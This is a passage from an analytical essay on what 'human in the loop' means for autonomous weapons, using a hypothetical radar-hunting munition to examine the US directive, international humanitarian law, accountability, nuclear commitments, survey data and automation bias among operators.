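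**Who starts the attack.** The commander who launches the munition starts a search. The launch cannot yet be an attack on the radar beside the ambulances, because nobody knows the radar is there. In the approval version, the attack on that radar starts when the operator commands it. In the veto version, it starts when a 15-second timer runs out, and in the unsupervised version, it starts when the sensor data match the target profile.

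A weapon is in the loop if it will not attack when the human does nothing; all other weapons attack anyway. Suppose the operator has fainted when the picture of the radar arrives. The approval version keeps searching until its two hours are up, whereas the veto version destroys the radar.

Every weapon needs someone to launch it, so the test must begin once a person or machine has picked out the particular target. If a person must still act after that for the attack to happen, the weapon is in the loop.

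**How long the human has.** In the veto version, the 15 seconds start at the match, before the operator has understood the picture. If the image takes four seconds to arrive and the stop command takes one second to travel back, the operator has ten seconds. An operator who is watching three munitions may have less. Experiments would have to show whether people can use a veto in so short a time, but the designer can at least state how many seconds the operator has.

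The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon depends on time, because operators must be able to stop the weapon before unacceptable damage occurs. If ten seconds is too short for that, the veto version is an autonomous weapon that does not qualify as operator-supervised.

**What the human can see.** An operator who receives a picture of the radar and its surroundings may notice the ambulances, but one who receives only the words "air-defence radar" and a confidence score has no reason to refuse. The approval version is labelled "in the loop" either way. In an example that the campaign group Article 36 used in 2014, a person presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. That person is in the loop by the 2012 definition, since the weapon cannot fire without the button. The label shows only that the attack needs a human command, so a rule meant to ensure informed commands has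 to require the information separately.

After an operator approves an attack on a radar, the munition may need another half minute to reach it, and an ambulance may arrive in that time. If the operator can no longer call off the attack, the weapon is still in the loop, but it is less safe than one with an abort command. An on-the-loop weapon differs from an out-of-the-loop weapon only in that an operator can stop its attack. If the enemy jams the radio link, the stop command can't reach the weapon, and it attacks as an out-of-the-loop weapon would, unless it is designed to abandon the attack when the link fails. A description of any on-the-loop weapon should therefore include what it does without a link.

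### Applying the questions to real weapons

A remotely piloted drone is the easiest case to classify. It is in the loop because the pilot watches a video feed, chooses a vehicle and fires, and the drone does not attack unless the pilot acts. It remains in the loop even if jamming cuts the link and it flies the last kilometre by itself, because the pilot has already chosen the vehicle. The directive treats such terminal guidance as semi-autonomous. But if the drone is allowed to switch to another vehicle when it loses the first, it is out of the loop for the attack on the second vehicle.

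Radar-guided air-to-air missiles have confused people more. A training card for British defence researchers, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, uses the American AMRAAM, in service since 1991, as an example. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, detects an aircraft there and calculates a course to hit it. According to the card, the human is in the loop if "the loop" means the pilot's decision to launch, but out of it if "the loop" means the missile's guidance to the target.

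Under the first of the six questions, this counts as "in", because the pilot decided to attack that aircraft. The Department of Defense likewise counts such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the target they selected. The classification therefore depends on how the pilot uses the missile. If the pilot fires it towards an area where enemy aircraft might be, without having picked one, the pilot has chosen only a place and a kind of target, and the missile selects which aircraft to attack.

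Sources disagree on how to label the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can shoot at incoming missiles by itself. In automatic mode it fires if the crew do nothing, so it cannot be in the loop. The crew can switch it off, which suggests it is on the loop, but *Warfare* puts it out of the loop because people react much more slowly than the gun. The entry compares it to a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area. A commander can turn the sentry gun off too, but it still selects and attacks targets by itself. According to the entry, the difference between "on" and "out" is generally one of degree.

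That seems right for these guns, and Human Rights Watch's rule about weak supervision leads to the same conclusion. Under the directive, the off switch also matters because supervision, together with the gun's defensive role and inanimate targets, exempts the Phalanx from senior review.

The difference between being in and on the loop can be small for the US Army's C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target but usually has little time to do so before the gun fires hundreds of rounds, and the system can also operate without human input. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli said that the human "just presses the button" that authorises the weapon to track and destroy. A single label would hide the fact that the C-RAM is in the loop when it waits for that button press, but otherwise on the loop at best.

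Israel's Harpy flies to an area, searches for radar emissions and dives on a radar it finds, much as the unsupervised munition does. Under the directive, a Harpy-type munition is autonomous because its commander has not selected a "specific target group". A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not. The chair in Geneva made nearly the same distinction. The Harpy's defenders could argue that it is semi-autonomous because the commander has selected the enemy's radars as the target, but those radars are a general class. Such a munition is also out of the loop unless it has a working link through which someone can stop it.

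An uncrewed wingman aircraft is the hardest to classify. The US Air Force is developing such aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, and Frank Kendall, then the air force secretary, described the pilot in 2022 as "calling plays" for them. If the pilot orders a wingman to destroy a particular launcher, the human is in the loop for that attack. If the pilot orders it to clear a valley of air defences, the aircraft finds the targets, and the human is on the loop if the pilot can follow and stop each attack, and out of it otherwise. If the wingman breaks off to shoot at something that threatens the pilot, that attack has to be classified separately.

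Commentators disagree even about how to classify the order itself. DiNapoli notes that one might be tempted to place a pilot who only gives the order on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of it. The six questions give a label for each kind of order rather than one for the aircraft, and a rule could forbid some orders and allow others.

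The table gives two labels for each of the three versions of the munition and for each of these weapons except the C-RAM. The first label applies to the attack on a particular target, and the second is one that someone could defend by drawing the loop elsewhere.

| Weapon | If nobody acts once the target is known | Label for this attack | Another label, from another loop | Category in the US directive |
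|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval version | No attack | In | Out, for the search | Semi-autonomous, if it has no other mode |
| Veto version | Attack after 15 seconds | On | In, for the launch | Operator-supervised autonomous, if the operator can stop it in time |
| Unsupervised version | Attack | Out | In, for the launch | Autonomous |
| Remotely piloted drone | No attack | In | On, for the autopilot | Semi-autonomous |
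| AMRAAM, fired at a chosen aircraft | No attack | In | Out, for the missile's homing | Semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Attack | On, or effectively out | In, for switching it on | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Harpy-type munition without a link | Attack | Out | In, for the launch | Autonomous |
| Uncrewed wingman | Depends on the order | In, on or out | In, for the order | Depends on its modes |

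For every row, a manufacturer can point to some decision that a human makes, so "human in the loop" in a brochure means little unless the manufacturer specifies which decision.

Some analysts want to widen the loop for the opposite reason, to bring more machines under scrutiny. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the AI-driven "kill chain", the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose planning software picks out the radar, an officer accepts the suggestion, and an ordinary missile flies to the coordinates. The missile is plainly semi-autonomous, and the officer is in the loop because the missile is not fired without the officer's command. The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover the software, even though the software did much of the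 selecting. Counting the whole chain as the weapon would close that gap, but it would also make the loop harder to define, since a chain contains dozens of decisions and officials would still have to decide which of them a person must make.

### The case for dropping the term

Several specialists would rather abandon these terms. Joseph Chapa, a US defence official, published the article *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"* in 2024. As DiNapoli recounts, Chapa applied General Norman Schwarzkopf's famous Gulf War briefing to an imaginary swarm of autonomous drones and argued that one could call the result in, on or out of the loop. Chapa also pointed out that Pentagon policy never mentions the loop, and thought that talking about it obscures human judgment and its connection to the laws of war.

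DiNapoli extends this argument by comparing weapons to adaptive cruise control. If the loop includes steering, the driver is in it, but if it covers only speed and distance, the driver is on it. The British training card has the same problem with a longer list of labels, which adds people "over", "beside" and "after" the loop. It also warns that human involvement can change during an operation. DiNapoli expects the boundary to become harder to find as armed forces adopt general-purpose AI that handles many tasks at once. The wingman partly supports this, but the difficulty there comes from giving one label to an aircraft that makes many decisions, and it mostly goes away when the label applies to a single attack.

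His second complaint is that the term sets no standard for what the human does. He cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who found nine roles that people play in automated decisions, including correcting errors, taking the blame and serving as a "warm body" whose job the rule protects. All nine count equally as a human in the loop. DiNapoli adds that the label applies whether or not the human is awake. He is wrong under the 2012 definition, because a sleeping operator cannot give the command that an in-the-loop weapon needs. His remark does apply to weapons on the loop, and a person who is awake but approves everything remains a serious problem for both kinds of weapon.

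The collision of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017 supports his third point, that the loop draws attention away from designers. Ten sailors died. The navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to one news report, nobody responsible for the technology faced any known consequences. An investigator who looks only at the person in the loop could likewise overlook flaws in a munition's design. This is a good reason to regulate design and training as well, but it does not show that the approval step is unimportant.

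DiNapoli's last objection is that the phrase puts the machine at the centre and defines people by their position relative to it, when war is a human activity and the machine is a tool. He would replace the loop with meaningful human control, exercised by various means from development to the attack itself, and he thinks the Pentagon already applies such a standard in a disjointed way. One problem with using this wording in a treaty is that a standard that adds up control over several stages might allow the unsupervised munition if the testing and planning were thorough enough. People who insist on approval for each target would not accept that.

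Asaro, the philosopher whose 2012 definition Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons adopted, had made a related complaint at the Geneva talks in March 2019. Speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, he said that a careful approach to controlling weapons "cannot be captured by gross terms". His examples included "in-the-loop" and "on-the-loop", but also "appropriate levels of human judgement", the Pentagon's own standard. He thought a detailed account of every weapon in every setting would be far too complex, so he offered three conditions as a starting point:

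- The commander or operator is fully aware of the target area in each attack and can react to changes since the planning.
- Someone takes an active mental part in every attack, with enough time to consider the target, the need to attack it and the likely side effects.
- Someone can quickly suspend or abort every attack.

These conditions require more than a human in the loop. The veto version fails the second condition because it can attack while the operator is thinking about something else. The approval version may fail the first if the operator sees one cropped image, and the third if nobody can recall the munition after approval. Asaro also wanted designers to make weapons incapable of operating without meaningful human control, which would rule out a munition that a software setting can switch to attacking on its own.

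### What can be said for keeping it

DiNapoli accepts that loops may be useful for describing "solitary, isolated, and defined decision-making cycles". One munition's attack on one radar comes close to that description. The directive draws a similar line without using the word "loop", based on whether an operator has selected the individual target, and even Asaro's conditions apply to every attack separately. The critics have shown that the phrase is useless when nobody specifies which decision it refers to, but not that it fails when the decision is specified.

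The term is also easier to test than "appropriate" or "meaningful". An engineer can put the munition in front of a suitable target on a test range, leave the operator's controls alone and see whether it attacks. Two engineers with different politics should get the same result, even though they might disagree about whether the operator's control was meaningful. The test only shows whether the weapon needs a command to attack, so a rule that uses the term also needs requirements for time, information and the power to abort.

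In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. According to the British card, this is the only such mention in Pentagon strategy and policy. A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove that human. The 2026 memorandum rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, which probably includes the framework, but the posture review was a separate document.

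The nuclear promise is clearer than most uses of "in the loop" because it specifies which actions need a human. The radar-hunting munition's operating manual could do the same in one sentence, saying that the munition may not attack a radar until an operator has seen that radar and commanded the attack.

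## What existing international law requires of the human

No treaty in force requires a human in the loop for conventional weapons. International humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons only through its general rules, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2018 when it argued for a new treaty. Any existing duty to have a person approve each attack must therefore come from rules that states wrote with other weapons in mind, and those rules support such a duty for some attacks but not others.

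### The rules on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel and Turkey, where companies make the Harpy and the Kargu, have not signed. These countries still have to follow most of the rules, because customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, treat all five of the following rules as custom:

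- Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52): attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time.
- No indiscriminate attacks (Article 51(4)): do not use a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and do not fail to direct one that could be.
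- Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)): do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Precautions (Article 57(2)(a)): do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm.
- Cancellation (Article 57(2)(b)): cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

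"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker does not have to take a precaution that would wreck the operation.

### How to derive an approval step

The argument for human approval begins with Article 57, which places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A munition cannot owe a legal duty, so these must be people. The United Nations (2019) summary of that year's Geneva talks records that many delegations thought only humans can comply with IHL. It also records a view that human judgement must come close in time to the attack.

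Proportionality compares civilian harm with military gain, and both depend on the situation. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a command post whose destruction would kill five civilians. Destroying it brings a greater military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Lawyers usually ask whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. Human Rights Watch argues that this standard involves ethical as well as legal judgement, and that nobody can program a weapon in advance for the endless variety of situations in a war.

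The commander who launches the radar-hunting munition does not know which radar it will find or who will be nearby, so nobody can weigh the harm from the strike against its benefit until the munition has found its target. If nobody sees the radar before the strike, excessive harm cannot "become apparent" to anyone who could cancel the attack. On this argument, a person must look at each target and decide, which is what the approval version provides.

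This is a serious argument, but it depends on what counts as "an attack". Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. It does not specify whether a two-hour search is one attack or each strike is a separate one, and states have not settled the point. If the whole search is the attack, the commander decided upon it at launch and could use what was known about the area to judge the expected harm. If each strike is an attack, nobody decided upon the strike on this radar in the unsupervised version.

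The cancellation rule has a similar difficulty, because it governs what people must do when they learn something but does not expressly require them to keep watching. Read alone, it would let an army avoid the duty to cancel by not looking. The duty to do everything feasible to verify the target partly prevents this. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an attacker must make full use of the weapon's own sensors, and of outside ones, when this is feasible and would make identification more reliable. The munition already carries a camera, so if it can also send a picture to an operator in time, the army needs a good reason not to have someone look.

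### Schmitt and Thurnher's reply

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, wrote their article in reply to the 2012 Human Rights Watch report that defined the three kinds of loop. They think critics of autonomous weapons confuse an unlawful weapon with the unlawful use of a lawful one. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were so inaccurate that firing them at cities was plainly illegal, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert.

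By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may still be lawful where there are no civilians, such as against a tank formation in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. The weapon would need a way to stay inside its area and arguably a time limit, since few places are always empty of civilians. An anti-personnel weapon meant for cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could tell civilians from soldiers.

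They do not expect machines to weigh military advantage against civilian harm in the foreseeable future, but they argue that people can do this weighing in advance. US forces already estimate civilian casualties with a standard method that considers a weapon's precision and blast, what nearby buildings are made of, and how likely it is that people are inside. A machine could make that estimate, and a person would decide beforehand how much harm is acceptable for each kind of target. Above that limit, the weapon would hold its fire or request guidance. They suggest that a limit of one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A commander who found the limit too high for the situation would lower it or not use the weapon.

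Limits set in advance make the law's demands programmable but crude. One limit for "a tank" has to cover both a tank that is shelling friendly troops and one that has broken down far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that engineers could set very cautious limits or let the weapon adjust them, for example when a tank is heading towards the battle. They add that the law holds people only to a standard of reasonableness, so it cannot demand perfection from machines. That is fair, but a person judged by that standard normally knows what is being attacked, while someone who sets a limit in advance knows only the category of target.

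They also concede that time matters. In an ordinary attack, people can sometimes reassess the target almost until impact. With an autonomous weapon, the last human judgement may be hours old. The older it is, the greater the risk of a result the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable using the weapon generally becomes. The law sets no fixed time limit, but a commander who lets the weapon search for two days will find the launch harder to defend than one who allows it two hours.

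Human approval does not guarantee that an attack is lawful, as two cases of human error illustrate. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters made a close visual pass of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. These cases do not show how an autonomous weapon would have performed in the same situations.

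Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that humans are "never really" out of the loop, because people still choose the weapon, its settings and where to send it. They are using the widest possible meaning of "the loop". They show that IHL regulates human decisions but does not require one immediately before every strike.

### The munition in the desert and beside a school

Suppose the commander sends the munition over 100 square kilometres of open desert. Drones have watched the area for a day and seen no civilians, and the munition cannot leave it. An enemy air-defence radar there is a military objective, and expected civilian harm is close to zero. All three versions can lawfully attack the radar. In the approval version, an operator might notice a herder's truck that the drones missed, but IHL does not require every check that could help. The unsupervised version would be harder to justify if the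 drones had left three days earlier and nomads often crossed the area.

Suppose the radar is in a town, next to a school, at ten in the morning on a school day. The radar is still a military objective, and the school is still a civilian object. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia explains that the defending side must also protect its civilians, most notably by not placing military objects close to civilian ones. The enemy has therefore probably failed in its own duty, but the attacker's duties to the children remain the same.

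In the approval version, the operator sees the playground and has to compare the likely deaths with the value of destroying this radar now. A picture of the scene doesn't show how much the air operation depends on the radar, so the operator also needs to know this or be able to ask the commander. Waiting until the school closes may be a feasible precaution. If the operator approves the attack although the harm is clearly excessive, it is illegal even though a human was fully in the loop.

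In the veto version, the operator has about ten usable seconds. If they recognise the school and realise that the harm would be excessive, Article 57(2)(b) requires them to stop the attack. But ten seconds is very little time to judge proportionality, and a commander who knows this cannot treat the veto as an adequate precaution. The legality of the attack therefore depends mostly on what the commander knew at launch.

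In the unsupervised version, the commander knew at launch that the town had schools, did not know where the radars were, and knew that the munition would strike them regardless of what stood beside them. It is hard to see how a reasonable commander could have concluded that the harm would not be excessive, so the launch would probably be unlawful. Engineers could make such a launch easier to defend by loading a map of schools and hospitals and programming the munition not to strike within 200 metres of them.

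Suppose they do this, but the school moved into an unmarked warehouse last week and the commander had no reasonable way to know. The munition destroys the radar and kills children, yet the commander may have broken no rule. Legally, proportionality depends on what an attacker reasonably expected, not on the result. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker who expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen has not violated the rule if five would have been acceptable. An operator looking at the warehouse might have seen the children arriving. Advocates of human approval want to prevent such deaths even when the law excuses them.

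The best legal argument for requiring human approval is the duty to choose the least harmful means, and it comes from Schmitt and Thurnher themselves. If an army expects an autonomous weapon to cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one, it must use the human-controlled one, unless that would lower the chance of success or put the operator at significant risk. They call this rule the key to the whole controversy. Existing law would therefore require a human in the loop over the town if the army had both the unsupervised version and the one needing human approval, along with a reliable radio link.

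If the enemy is jamming the link, however, the army can argue that the approval version would probably fail and that the rule therefore no longer requires the army to use it. The army would still have to show that an unsupervised attack over the town met all the other rules. The rule also doesn't clearly oblige an army that owns only unsupervised munitions to buy an approval version. States must review the legality of new weapons before using them, but these reviews mainly cover a weapon's normal use, not every town where an army might use it.

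### Humanity and public conscience

A different legal argument relies on the Martens Clause, which was proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and is repeated in Additional Protocol I. The clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons violate both principles because a machine feels no compassion and cannot appreciate the value of the life it takes.

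Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On the narrowest reading, it only reminds states that customary law still applies where treaties don't cover a case. Others treat humanity and public conscience as independent legal standards, so that a weapon could be illegal because it violates them. Antonio Cassese took a middle position, using them to interpret unclear rules. Only the second reading could produce a human-in-the-loop requirement without relying on another rule.

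Schmitt and Thurnher object that the Martens Clause applies only where no treaty does, and that treaties and custom now cover weapons so thoroughly that it rarely matters. Human Rights Watch considers the lack of specific rules on autonomy to be the kind of gap the clause was meant to fill. The history of blinding lasers suggests that the clause has a more modest role, which is to support the case for a treaty that makes the prohibition clear. Campaigners and governments appealed to humanity and public conscience in the early 1990s, and in 1995 states adopted a protocol that banned the lasers before armies had used them widely.

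Anyone who relies on public conscience also has to show what it demands. Human Rights Watch cites a 2013 survey in which 55 per cent of Americans, and 73 per cent of those on active military duty, opposed the trend towards fully autonomous weapons. It cautions that polls alone are not enough, because question wording can influence answers and people may reply without moral reflection, so it also counts statements by experts and governments.

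A newer and larger survey shows how much the wording matters. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

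| Country | AI suggests attacks during combat | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
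| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. (Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the midpoint as 3.5, but the scale starts at 1.) People in the same countries agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions without human control. Some respondents may have assumed that switching on a defence system counts as controlling it. Others may hold the principle but make an exception for defence.

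A campaigner could accurately quote the last column, and a defence ministry the middle one. The survey asked about a defensive system, so neither column measures opinion of a munition that crosses a front line to hunt for radars. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled opposition would have mattered more if the question had described an offensive system. The averages may also slightly overstate acceptance. About one respondent in eight rated none of the six uses, mostly because they felt unable to judge, and people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to be in that group.

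The best predictor of support, even for the autonomous system, was a belief that AI benefits society. Moral objections to lethal autonomy had a clear but much smaller effect on answers about that system, and almost none on support for military AI overall. The survey therefore partly measures enthusiasm for AI, which is not what "public conscience" means in the Martens Clause. The results are decent evidence that people in nine countries want human control over killing, but they only weakly support the claim that public conscience already forbids the unsupervised munition.

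### Who answers for the deaths

Human Rights Watch (2019) told governments in Geneva that fully autonomous weapons would leave a gap in individual criminal responsibility. Schmitt and Thurnher reject this claim because someone always programs the weapon and someone launches it. A person who programs it to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a place where civilians and fighters mix. A commander who orders the attack commits the same crime.

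Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is also criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if he or she knew or should have known about them and did nothing to prevent or punish them. Schmitt and Thurnher apply this to a commander who should have known that someone had programmed a weapon to commit crimes. They would hold the weapon's designers responsible only if the designers had designed it for that purpose.

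A gap in accountability appears when nobody did wrong, as when a munition mistakes an ambulance for a radar vehicle and nobody intended or foresaw the error. Command responsibility does not close this gap, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a munition cannot commit one. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that holding someone responsible is even harder when the operator cannot understand how an AI system works, and that victims who sue the developers also face legal obstacles.

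Requiring human approval closes this gap only partly. An operator who makes the same honest mistake is no more guilty of a crime than the commander. But if the picture clearly showed a red cross on the vehicle, a prosecutor would have evidence of what the operator knew. An unsupervised weapon can record the same picture without anyone having seen it.

The accountability gap concerns individuals more than states. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. Using an autonomous weapon does not remove that responsibility. But if an attack broke no rule because everyone acted reasonably, there may be no violation to compensate, and a court may award the families of the dead nothing.

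### Why policing is different

Outside armed conflict, human rights law sets a much stricter standard. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing. Human Rights Watch derives three conditions from UN standards for police: force must be necessary, it must be proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life or prevent serious injury. A soldier in war may attack a radar and its crew because they are military targets, whereas a police officer may shoot only in response to what a person is doing at that moment, and only if nothing else will stop it.

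That is much harder to express as a target profile. A camera may recognise a gun, but the officer also has to judge whether the person holding it is about to fire, is surrendering or is a child with a toy. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine could not calm the person down, and that people may behave oddly when a robot confronts them, which the machine could misread as a threat. Better technology may weaken some of these arguments, as it may weaken those about the battlefield. But other means will still have to be tried first, which is a reason to rely on a person who can talk to the suspect and then decide.

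General Comment 36, issued by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, comes close to setting a rule. It advises states not to develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or peace, unless they can establish that using them respects the right to life. The comment is authoritative but not itself binding, and states can argue that they meet its exception. Still, a police force that wanted to arm an unsupervised robot would have a far weaker legal case than an army that sent the munition over an empty desert. In armed conflict, whether a killing is arbitrary depends mainly on IHL, so human rights law adds little to the analysis of the radar.

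### What states agreed in 2019

The closest thing to an international statement on the human role is a set of eleven Guiding Principles, which the GGE drafted and the parties to the CCW endorsed by consensus in November 2019. They affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on their use, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (2018 draft, quoted by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, 2019).

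A commander can keep responsibility without deciding on each target. One who launches the unsupervised munition and accepts responsibility for whatever it strikes can claim to follow the principle. The eleventh principle, which the experts added in 2019, allows human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so careful design and testing could count, as could approval. The ICRC welcomed the addition but named the loss of human control over the use of force as its primary concern.

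The principles are also not law. The experts adopted them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", according to the text reprinted by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Arms Control Association reported that the states that endorsed them could not agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument. Some delegations thought current IHL was sufficient. The states could agree on the principles because the wording on responsibility suits both governments that want a human to approve every strike and governments that do not.

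### The nuclear exception

Governments have been more willing to demand a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, though through policy rather than a treaty. A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from a president's nuclear decisions, but it has probably lapsed because President Trump rescinded the memorandum it accompanied.

In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. Because the statement is in a statute, it is more durable than a policy that a president can revoke by memorandum.

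Other nuclear powers have made similar but less specific commitments. In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in a pledge to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were not part of either statement. None of these commitments is a treaty, and a new leader could abandon them.

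A government gives up less by promising human control over nuclear weapons than by promising it over conventional ones. Leaders already want to make any decision to launch nuclear weapons themselves, and they hope never to make it. An air force may have to attack dozens of radars in one night while the enemy jams its radio links, so it could lose aircraft and crews if a human had to approve each attack. That helps explain why the same government can insist on a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but refuse to make it a legal rule for conventional ones.

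## Testing whether the human decision is real

An operator who approves every attack without looking at the image of the target is still a human in the loop, but ambulances parked beside a targeted radar are no safer than they would be if the weapon attacked without supervision. A rule on human approval therefore has to require that the operator judge each attack before approving it.

### How approval becomes a formality

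Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An operator makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a television van that the munition has labelled as a radar. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. The veto version is especially prone to errors of omission, since an operator who sees no alert about ambulances may let the 15 seconds run out.

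Careless approval is also more likely when people only monitor a process, because they can lose track of what is going on around it. Psychologists call this a loss of situation awareness. Jungherr and colleagues note that people then find it harder to step in when they need to.

Heavy workloads have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven targeting system needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. Schwarz and Renic cite a rate of 80 approvals an hour for Maven, which gives a person 45 seconds for each target.

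Skills also decay when people rarely use them. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how people may treat a machine's output as a substitute for seeking information themselves. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. An operator who has learned from the munition what a radar looks like may struggle to notice when the munition is wrong.

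Each problem leaves traces in the records of an operation, but each trace can also have an innocent cause.

| Problem | What the records may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Approval rates near 100 per cent and no requests for more data | The machine is very accurate |
| Lost situation awareness | Approvals continue after the scene has changed | The picture did not show the change |
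| Overload | A few seconds per case, with no extra time for hard ones | Operators had studied the targets beforehand |
| Skill decay | More errors than before when operators work without the machine | The cases have become harder |

### Why the approval rate is a poor measure

Suppose the munition flags 100 targets over a campaign, of which 90 are air-defence radars and ten are false targets, such as weather radars or television vans. If an operator rejects 5 per cent of the true targets and 30 per cent of the false ones, the army attacks 85.5 true targets and 7 false ones on average. The share of attacks aimed at false targets is then about 7.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the operator rejected nothing. If the operator rejects 80 per cent of the false targets and still 5 per cent of the true ones, the share falls to about 2.3 per cent.

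If the machine flags T true and F false targets, and the operator rejects a fraction t of the true ones and f of the false ones, the share of attacks that are wrongful is F(1 − f) / [T(1 − t) + F(1 − f)]. When t equals f, this share stays at F / (T + F) no matter how many targets the operator rejects. The operator improves the weapon's accuracy only by rejecting a larger fraction of the false targets than of the true ones.

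| Operator | True targets attacked | False targets attacked | Approval rate | Wrongful share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Rejects 7.5% at random | 83.3 | 9.3 | 92.5% | 10% |
| Rejects 5% of true and 30% of false | 85.5 | 7 | 92.5% | 7.6% |
| Rejects 5% of true and 80% of false | 85.5 | 2 | 87.5% | 2.3% |

An inspector who looked only at approval rates could not tell the weak check from random refusals, and would see a difference of five percentage points between the weak and strong checks. If the munition were wrong in only one of 100 cases, a perfect operator would approve 99 per cent of them.

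A higher refusal rate does not prove better judgement either. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI was right 85 per cent of the time. One group followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often than the other, and the answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time. An army that rewarded operators for refusing strikes could also get more refusals and worse decisions.

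An army needs to know t and f, but in a war it often never learns which of its targets were false. It can measure t and f in exercises by planting pictures of known false targets among the real ones. With 50 planted pictures, the weak operator would reject about 15 and the strong one about 40, a difference far too large to be chance. The planted pictures should be about as rare as real errors, because an operator who expects half the pictures to be planted will check them more carefully than operators do in practice.

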